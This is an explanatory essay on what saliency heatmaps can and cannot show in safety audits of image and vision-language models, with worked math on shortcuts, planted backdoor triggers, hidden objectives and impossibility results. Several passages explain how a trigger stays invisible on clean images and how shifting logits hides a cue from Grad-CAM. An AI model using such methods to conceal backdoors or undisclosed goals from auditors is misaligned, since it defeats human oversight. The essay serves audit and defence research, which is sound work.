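# What heatmaps can and cannot support in safety audits of vision and multimodal models

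## Heatmaps, hidden faults and the claims an audit makes

A heatmap, often called a saliency map, is an image overlay that shows how much each pixel or region of a picture influences one output of a model. Researchers compute heatmaps for neural networks that classify images and for vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. These networks contain millions of parameters and no readable rules, so developers and auditors use heatmaps to look for faults that an accuracy test would miss.

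Suppose an auditor receives a trained classifier that a hospital is about to use to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The model is a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. Unknown to the auditor, it detects arthritis by a hospital tag printed on some of the radiographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) open *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with this case, using an engineer instead of an auditor, and ask whether someone with no prior knowledge of the tag could discover the problem from explanations of the model's outputs. A heatmap seems a natural tool for this. If the bright patch is on the tag and the knee joint stays dark, the auditor has a reason to stop the deployment. If the bright patch is on the joint, it is less clear what the auditor may conclude.

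Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a real example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognizing which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

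The study includes heatmaps with a bright spot on a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Those heatmaps come from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. They show that the token identifies the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Retellings can conflate the two networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes a single classifier that both detected pneumonia and had learned to recognise hospitals by cues such as the token.

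An experiment without heatmaps gave better evidence about the pneumonia task. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network relied on it more and did worse elsewhere.

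### How the main methods compute a heatmap

An attribution method computes the scores in a heatmap. Knowing four of these methods is enough to follow most of the literature. Each starts from one image and one output, usually the score for one class.

The oldest of the gradient methods in common use is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, where the importance of a pixel is simply the size of its weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels:

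$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} |w_{ij,\text{colour}}|$$

The value of the heatmap $M$ at each pixel is the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and there the score may have flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gradient gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$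 with a baseline $x'$, for pictures usually a black image, and adds up the derivatives along the straight line between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores over all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If a classifier gives an X-ray an arthritis score of 0.90 and the black image 0.02, the pixel scores sum to 0.88. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 runs of the network approximates the integral.

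Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale and deeper in the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average the derivative of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, and then add the maps together with those weights:

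$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretched over the picture. This is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs, while gradient heatmaps look like scattered dots. On an X-ray, a single blob can cover a tag and much of the area around it.

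Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus gave no formula. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets the procedure out as an algorithm that amounts to

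$$H = \sum_{n}(1 - M_n)\left(1 - \frac{f(x \odot M_n)}{f(x)}\right)$$

Each mask $M_n$ is 0 over the covered region and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying the image $x$ by it blacks out that region. The second bracket is the relative drop in the score, and a last step rescales the map to sum to one. Suppose the arthritis score is 0.90, covering the tag lowers it to 0.30, and covering the joint lowers it to 0.85. Before rescaling, the tag gets 0.67 and the joint about 0.06.

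None of the four formulas describes the mechanism, that is, how the network combines its inputs into an output.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and hidden objectives

The hospital tag is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and perhaps other rules too. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around.

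A shortcut can arise without anyone intending it, because the data contain a regularity and the training procedure rewards any rule that works. The cue is part of ordinary images, so the shortcut acts on them all the time, and it makes the model more accurate as long as the cue and the label occur together. The usual test set therefore cannot expose it, because developers split that set off at random from the same collection as the training images. The errors begin when the cue no longer predicts the label, as happened with the pneumonia network in Indiana.

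A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger, a particular pattern or condition, appears in the input. One way to plant a backdoor is to modify pixels in training images, as Denain and Steinhardt (2022) did with six ResNet-50 networks in *Auditing Visualizations*. The networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, which lack the trigger, but their accuracy was close to zero on images that contained it. An auditor who tests such a model only on clean images will therefore see nearly normal accuracy.

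Shortcuts and backdoors are more alike than their definitions suggest. To build test models with a known shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of one age group, much as an attacker would add a trigger. Backdoors differ from shortcuts in intention and, more usefully for an audit, in how often the cue appears once the model is in use. A hospital prints its tags every day, whereas an attacker picks a trigger that nobody else will produce by accident.

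A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquires in training and does not disclose, but that shapes its outputs. The idea hardly applies to a network that sorts knees into two classes. It matters for vision-language models and other systems whose answers leave room for choice. For example, training might push a model that describes photographs of household goods for shoppers towards selling one manufacturer's products. Each description could be accurate, yet the descriptions could consistently favour that manufacturer in what they mention and omit. A developer could install such a goal, or it could come from a training signal that rewarded something slightly different from what the developer wanted. There is no typical rate at which a hidden objective affects ordinary inputs. It might bias every answer a little, or change nothing until a question is relevant to the goal.

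### What the auditor can examine

Which of these faults an auditor can investigate depends on access. An auditor with access only to outputs can submit images and record scores. This is enough for occlusion, which, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, requires no access to the model's structure, weights or gradients. Covering an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a 16-pixel square, without overlap, takes 196 runs, and a finer map takes many more. The auditor can also edit the image, for example by pasting in the tag or painting it out, to see whether the diagnosis changes. If the interface returns only a label, even occlusion becomes crude, because the auditor can't detect any effect too small to change the label.

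With access to the weights, an auditor can use the other three methods, which all need derivatives from inside the network. Grad-CAM needs the feature maps too. Access also lets the auditor intervene on internal features, for instance by switching one off and running the image again.

An auditor who has the training images and labels can count how often a tag occurs with each diagnosis before computing any heatmap. Zech and colleagues found a similar association in X-rays from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients than emergency department patients (41.1% against 32.8%), and their networks could tell the two groups' X-rays apart without a single error. The inpatient and emergency departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only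 later, when they looked through the images by hand.

A reference model is a comparison model trained for the same task and believed to be free of the fault. Denain and Steinhardt trained twelve that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, so that they could judge whether a suspect model's heatmaps differed from normal ones by more than normal ones differ from each other. Few auditors of a commercial system will have twelve such models. If the fault is a shortcut, a reference model trained on the same tagged X-rays would probably learn to use the same tag, and the comparison would show nothing unusual. The auditor would need reference models trained on cleaner data, and therefore some idea of what was wrong with the original data.

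### The six claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), which is about automated vehicles, treats it as one kind of assurance case, an auditable document that argues for a claim from evidence in a given context.

For the knee classifier, the argument might have to include any of these statements:

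1. This region influenced this output.
2. The model relies on a named cue across a stated population of images.
3. The model does not rely on that cue across that population.
4. The model relies on no unlisted shortcut.
5. The model has no backdoor.
6. The model has no hidden objective.

Claim 1 is about one image, such as "The tag raised the arthritis score for this patient." It is the only one of the six that a heatmap addresses directly, but a claim based on the heatmap may still be wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with one network and 38.1% with another. When radiologists marked a single representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8%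 of the time. A miss could mean that the network used something other than the disease, or that the map showed the influence in the wrong place, and the hit rate alone is not enough to tell which. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the same ambiguity as their reason for justifying their method by axioms instead of by experiment.

Claims 2 and 3 concern a population and a cue that the auditor can name. Even an accurate heatmap of one patient's knee does not establish either claim, because the tag may have mattered for that patient and few others. Both claims require a rate, such as the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues define. They start with images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, then add the tag and measure the share that moves into that class. In their experiments, a model that scores above 0.85 counts as relying on the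 cue, and one that scores below 0.1 for every cue and class tested counts as normal. A model at 0.4 is neither, so any claim that a model does not rely on a cue depends on a tolerance, even if the audit report does not mention one. It also depends on the sample size. If an auditor adds the tag to 300 randomly chosen X-rays and no diagnosis changes, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence.

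The population sampled matters just as much. A classifier may rely on the tag, which only some hospitals print. An auditor who samples only from a hospital that doesn't print it could correctly report that the tag had no part in any diagnosis there, but the finding would be of no use to a hospital that does.

Claims 4, 5 and 6 are about everything the model might do. The auditor can no longer test them by adding a named cue and counting the results, because each claim denies that any such cue exists. No number of normal-looking heatmaps can prove that there is no unlisted shortcut, though one counterexample can refute it. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH chest X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An auditor could therefore rule out the metal token and still have a network that recognised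 the hospital from most parts of the image.

The search space is larger for backdoors, and an attacker deliberately picks a trigger that is hard to find. A patch of three by three pixels in 24-bit colour can take about $10^{65}$ different forms, not counting its possible positions in the image. Clean images contain none of the forms an attacker would choose, so their heatmaps can provide evidence of a backdoor only if it also changes how the model processes clean images.

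The claim that a model has no hidden objective is broader still, because it covers the reasons for the outputs as well as the outputs themselves. The stars and moons example showed that different rules can agree on every picture in a test set. Similarly, a model that describes household goods honestly and one that favours a particular manufacturer could give identical answers to every question an auditor asked, provided none of the questions gave the second model an opportunity to promote that manufacturer's products.

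## What a heatmap computes and what it leaves out

An auditor usually needs to know more than which parts of one picture influenced one output, because a decision to deploy depends on what the model will do with other pictures. The model's behavior on those pictures depends on its mechanism, and two models with different mechanisms can have the same heatmap. Functions of two or three inputs can show this and are small enough to check by hand.

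### Which inputs matter and how the model combines them

We can reduce the knee X-ray to two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the hospital tag is present and 0 if it is absent. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the joint looks arthritic and 0 if it looks healthy. One model multiplies the two inputs, $x_1x_2$, and another averages them, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both models output 1 for a knee that looks arthritic and has a tag, the input (1, 1).

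Now compute integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the baseline. Every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input has the form $(\alpha, \alpha)$. For the product, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on that line, so the tag's score is

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For the average, the derivative is 1/2 everywhere, so the tag again scores 1/2. The joint gets the other half in both models. The two heatmaps are identical, but for a healthy knee with a tag, at (1, 0), the product model outputs 0 and the average model outputs 1/2.

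A third model, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, outputs 1 if either input is 1. Its derivative on the line is $1-\alpha$, which also integrates to 1/2. This model gives every tagged knee the highest score, healthy or not. The product model instead gives an arthritic knee a score of 0 whenever the hospital doesn't print tags.

The heatmaps agree because their scores must meet two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues require two inputs with equal values to receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output. So when a symmetric function of two equal inputs goes from 0 to 1, each input must score 1/2. SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over all the subsets of other inputs that could be present, gives the same scores for the same reason.

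| | $x_1x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Input gradient, each input | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Relative drop when one input becomes 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Input gradients and occlusion give different raw values for the three models, but software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes much of the difference. Once the scores add up to one, the product and the average look the same again. The third model's heatmap is blank because each input is enough without the other, so removing either one changes nothing. An auditor could conclude from the blank map that the tag was harmless, even though the tag alone produces the top score. Real images can have this kind of redundancy. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues divided into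 49 regions, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their method, integrated gradients, does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which proposes a way to split a change in output into individual and joint effects, makes the same criticism. Integrated gradients assigns credit to individual inputs and does not separately report effects that two inputs produce only in combination.

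*Explaining Explanations* (2020) presents Integrated Hessians, a method for adding the missing entries. It applies integrated gradients again to the scores from the first pass, which gives a score for every pair of inputs. For the three models above, the score for the pair is 1/4, 0 and −1/4, so the method distinguishes them. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs to score, and pair scores still leave out any effect that needs three pixels at once.

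How a heatmap divides credit among inputs depends partly on convention. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the entire output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line between the baseline and the input. The averaging rule behind SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through this case, concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

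### A trigger that is present and a trigger that is absent

Add a third input $t$, a single pixel that serves as a trigger:

$$f(x_1, x_2, t) = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 10\max(0,\, t-0.5)$$

This is the averaging model with a backdoor. The second term is zero when $t$ is at most 0.5 and quickly overwhelms the first above that. A network can represent this function exactly, since $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the ReLU that most image classifiers use.

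On a clean image, (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. The derivative with respect to $t$ is zero because the function is flat there. Integrated gradients multiplies an average derivative by the distance from the baseline, and here both are zero. Occlusion sets $t$ to 0, which is already its value. All three methods therefore give the trigger pixel exactly zero, and the rest of the heatmap matches that of the averaging model without a backdoor. The heatmap is the same if the trigger pixel is dark grey (0.4, for example).

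On the triggered image, (1, 1, 1), the output is 6. The derivative with respect to $t$ is 0 on the first half of the path and 10 on the second, so integrated gradients gives $t$ a score of 5 and the other two inputs 1/2 each. Occlusion gives a similar result, with the output falling by 83% without the trigger and by 8% without the tag. The earlier heatmap did not show the backdoor, but the trigger now accounts for most of the attribution.

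A heatmap can therefore miss a trigger that isn't in the image. Testing more clean images doesn't help in this example, because the model with the backdoor and the one without it compute the same thing on all of them. The example is a limiting case, since a backdoor in a trained network may have side effects on clean images, which some detection methods look for.

An all-white baseline, (1, 1, 1), exposes the backdoor on a clean image, but only because the trigger happens to be a white pixel, which the baseline contains. Along the path from this baseline to the clean image, the output falls from 6 to 1, and integrated gradients gives $t$ a score of −5. A uniform baseline would not contain a small patch of particular colours, and an auditor who could choose a baseline that did would already know the trigger. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that each proof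 singling out integrated gradients as the right method fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of the same kind as these examples. It treats reading a heatmap as a statistical test. An auditor has the heatmap scores for one image and must decide whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as an output that falls when a given pixel gets slightly darker. The auditor may use any rule to turn the heatmap scores into a decision. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the behaviour in a model that has it, and its specificity is the probability that it clears a model that doesn't. Both are worst-case values over all the models in some class.

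Someone who ignores the heatmap and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The theorem states that, under its assumptions, no rule does better:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule has at least a 0.9 probability of flagging any model that has the behaviour, it also has at least a 0.9 probability of flagging the worst-case model that doesn't.

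The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is moderately rich. Roughly, the class must contain functions that can bend between the baseline and the image, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

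One input is enough to see why completeness causes trouble. Compare two functions, both of which are 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$:

$$r(x) = x, \qquad s(x) = 2x - 4\max(0,\, x-0.75)$$

The function $r$ rises steadily, while $s$ rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls. With only one input, completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet dimming the pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers $r$ to 0.9 and raises $s$ to 1.2, and no rule can recover this difference from identical scores. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because both methods also give zero to an input that has no effect. If a model is a sum of functions of separate pixels, the method therefore scores each pixel as if its function stood alone, and replacing any $r$ in the sum with $s$ would leave the heatmap unchanged.

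The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often trained networks resemble $s$. In Bilodeau and colleagues' image experiments, the common methods still often came close to random guessing, though detection rates depend heavily on the fault and the task. The theorem does not cover the input gradient, which is not complete, and they show that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the example, the slope of $s$ at 1 is −2, which correctly predicts that a little dimming raises the output. The prediction fails for heavier dimming, as the output is down to 0.8 at $x=0.4$.

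They also prove that one can answer a well-defined question of this kind without any attribution method, by running the model on altered images. They estimate that a question about ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The exemption for input gradients offers less reassurance than it seems to, because Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a negative result that includes them. They start with the set of functions that the model might be, given what the auditor knows and the model's output at one point. They call an explanation informative only if the functions it doesn't rule out form a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. If all the auditor knows is that the model is differentiable, a gradient is never informative by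 this definition, because any function in the original set can be altered in a tiny neighbourhood of the point to have the required gradient without changing its values at other sample points. Gradients are also uninformative for functions that are linear except for minute wiggles.

Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave the implications for image classification to later research. However, their proof for gradients doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, so it should also apply to an image with 50,176 pixels. Gradients become informative if the auditor has a bound on how steep and how curved the model's function is, or a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input and not just at the input itself. An ordinary heatmap doesn't come with such a guarantee.

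### The same probabilities with a different heatmap

The results so far concern different models that share a heatmap. The reverse also occurs. A classifier normally computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every image, because each exponential in the softmax gains a factor $e^{g(x)}$ that cancels between numerator and denominator. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. Many attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, usually start from a logit.

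In the knee classifier, this could hide the tag entirely. Suppose the arthritis logit is $3x_1 + x_2$, so that the tag counts three times as much as the joint, and the logit for a healthy knee is 0. For a tagged, arthritic knee, the probability of arthritis is 0.98. Subtracting $3x_1$ from both logits makes the arthritis logit $x_2$ and the healthy logit $-3x_1$. The probability is still 0.98, and the tag affects the diagnosis exactly as much as before, but the gradient of the arthritis logit with respect to the tag drops from 3 to 0. A heatmap for "arthritis" now highlights only the joint.

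Such a change is practical in a large network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports making it to a VGG19, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The change strongly distorted Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits but did not affect those computed from the probabilities.

An auditor can eliminate $g$ by differentiating the probability or the difference between two logits. Because the choice of output can change the heatmap, an audit report should state which output its heatmaps explain. Satisfying the axioms does not prevent this problem. Implementation invariance, one of the requirements of Sundararajan and colleagues, requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. But the altered and unaltered networks compute different logits, so a method can satisfy the axiom and still produce two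 different heatmaps for the same diagnostic behaviour. Using a quantity downstream of the softmax does not solve every problem either. Srinivas and Fleuret also give an example where the gradients of the training loss diverge considerably although the loss values do not.

Logit gradients often pick out recognisable objects, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like, and that gradients look sensible when this implicit model is close to the real distribution of pictures. In experiments with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gradients became more structured and more explanatory when extra training brought the implicit model closer to the real distribution, and less so when training moved it further away. They conjecture that ordinary training has some of the same effect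 by accident. If so, a crisp outline of a knee may reflect what the network has learned about knees in general more than what separates an arthritic knee from a healthy one.

### Heat on a region with no path to the output

Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that don't affect the output, because it averages the derivatives across each feature map. Suppose a single feature map has two cells, an upper and a lower, each with the value 1, and the output is twice the upper cell. The derivatives are 2 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to get a weight of 1 for the whole map. It multiplies both cells by this weight, so the lower cell comes out as bright as the upper one even though the output doesn't depend on it.

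In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a full-scale network to test heatmaps, in which the bottom of the image cannot affect the output. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG16 and trained the network on ImageNet with one restriction. The last convolutional layer has 14 rows of cells, and they fixed at zero all the weights leading from the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, could not influence any output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct label among its top five answers 87.0% of the time, against 90.4% without the restriction.

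They then made two sets of 100 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the dead zone. They made one set by joining pairs of photographs and the other with an image generator. To measure the misplaced heat, they divided the norm of the heatmap within the dead zone by the norm of the whole heatmap (the norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so this isn't a percentage of the heat). Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the photographs and 0.216 on the generated images. A uniform heatmap would score about 0.49, so Grad-CAM did much better than that, but the correct score was zero. EigenCAM, one of the eight related methods in the comparison, did no better than a uniform heatmap, scoring 0.517 and 0.558.

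Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters and the lower half of its output has no effect on the prediction, the expected Grad-CAM score in that half is still positive wherever the image isn't black, and the lower bound on the score grows with the brightness of the patch. The proof covers only untrained networks, which is why the experiment was necessary.

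The error is dangerous because the heatmaps look right. The heat in the dead zone falls on an animal of the predicted species. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, warns that a map can overlap the object and still be unfaithful to a model that relied on the background.

HiResCAM was the only method that put no heat in the dead zone. It multiplies derivatives and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the derivatives first, which gives 2 and 0 in the two-cell example. But its maps were blank over 61% of the image, including 37% that could influence the output. A cell in a late layer depends on pixels well beyond the area beneath it, so pixels in the middle of the picture could still affect the output through cells higher up. A tag in that middle band could have changed the answer while the map showed zero there.

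How far this carries over to other networks depends on their last layers. The ResNet-50 in the knee example averages each final feature map over all its cells before a single linear layer computes the logits. Every cell in a map therefore has the same derivative, and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. This form of the failure shouldn't affect the knee classifier, although the mismatch between cells and pixels remains. Integrated gradients avoids the failure in any network because it satisfies what *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the function get zero. The converse doesn't hold, since the trigger pixel gets zero even though it affects the function.

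### Can intervention rescue the heatmap?

Defenders of heatmaps can accept all of this and make the more modest claim that a heatmap helps an auditor choose where to look. The auditor picks a bright region, alters it, runs the model again and reports only what the second run confirms. The resulting statement applies to a single image, such as "the tag raised the score on this X-ray". Theorems about inferring behaviour from attribution scores alone don't apply to it, because the evidence comes from the intervention.

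Painting over a highlighted region works well against false alarms. If an auditor paints over the dead zone of the masked VGG16, the output doesn't change, so the auditor can discard Grad-CAM's highlight. If someone has added a function to the logits that makes the heatmap highlight an irrelevant corner, painting over the corner leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring such tests in probabilities or accuracy, never in logits alone. Intervention can also distinguish the product from the average, since removing the tag reduces the product to 0 and the average to 1/2.

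Altering regions of the image does much less to catch what a heatmap omits. In the knee classifier with the altered logits, the tag is dark, so an auditor who alters only bright regions never tests it. Testing every region would find the tag, but without any help from the heatmap. Even that would miss the model that needs only one of its two cues, because the auditor has to remove both cues together to see an effect. With 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, there are 19,110 pairs to try, and about $10^{59}$ combinations in all. Covering parts of a picture also can't reveal a trigger that is absent from it. The auditor has to add the right pattern, and a clean image gives no hint of what it is.

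An intervention can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that an image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, which could be enough to lower the score. Covering the hospital tag with a black square both removes the tag and adds a square, so the test confirms only that the network scores these two images differently. Attributing that difference to the tag requires a control, such as an identical square over an empty part of the film.

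A confirmed result may not hold for other inputs. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactual explanations, which report a nearby input that gets a different answer, are as uninformative as gradients when the model could be any differentiable function. A successful intervention is also a counterfactual explanation. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but with a complex model neither is certain. They propose that whoever supplies an explanation must also state the range of inputs over which it remains valid. They developed this proposal for tables with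 a few meaningful columns, and it is unlikely to transfer easily to pixels.

An auditor can also generalize from one image to many by repeating the intervention on a random sample and reporting a rate, as claims 2 and 3 require. The rate applies to the population sampled, even if the network's behavior changes sharply from one X-ray to the next.

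## Checking a heatmap method on models with planted faults

An auditor who uses heatmaps to decide where to look needs to know how often they point to the right place. The auditor can't measure this on the model under audit, whose faults are still unknown, but can test the attribution method on models with known properties, starting with the easiest to produce, a network that has learned nothing.

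### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues computed a heatmap for a trained network, erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

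In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", the largest network Adebayo et al. tested was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, from the output down towards the image, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network was randomized. This method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also stayed the same.

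When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers starting from the top, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a junco after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when they ranked the pixels by score, with negative scores below positive ones, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline survives because integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. For example, four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 might have average gradients of 2, −1, 1 and 3 in the trained network and −1, 2, −2 and 1 in the random one. Their scores are then 0, 0, 0.9 and 2.4 for the trained network and 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8 for the random one. If the software displays absolute values, both heatmaps are dark on the background and bright on the object. A white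 hospital tag on a dark film could appear bright in a heatmap for the same reason.

Some heatmaps also trace edges whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that applies one random filter $w$, three pixels by three, across the image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The derivative of its output $S$ with respect to a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

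where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an even region, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge some of them differ, and the derivative changes. The resulting map resembles the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model at all. Edges often coincide with the object in the picture, which makes such a map look like a sensible explanation.

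A second test randomizes the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM produced clearly different heatmaps for these networks than for normally trained ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit's shape was still clearly visible with integrated gradients. This test takes longer than the first because the auditor has to train a network, and it requires the training data.

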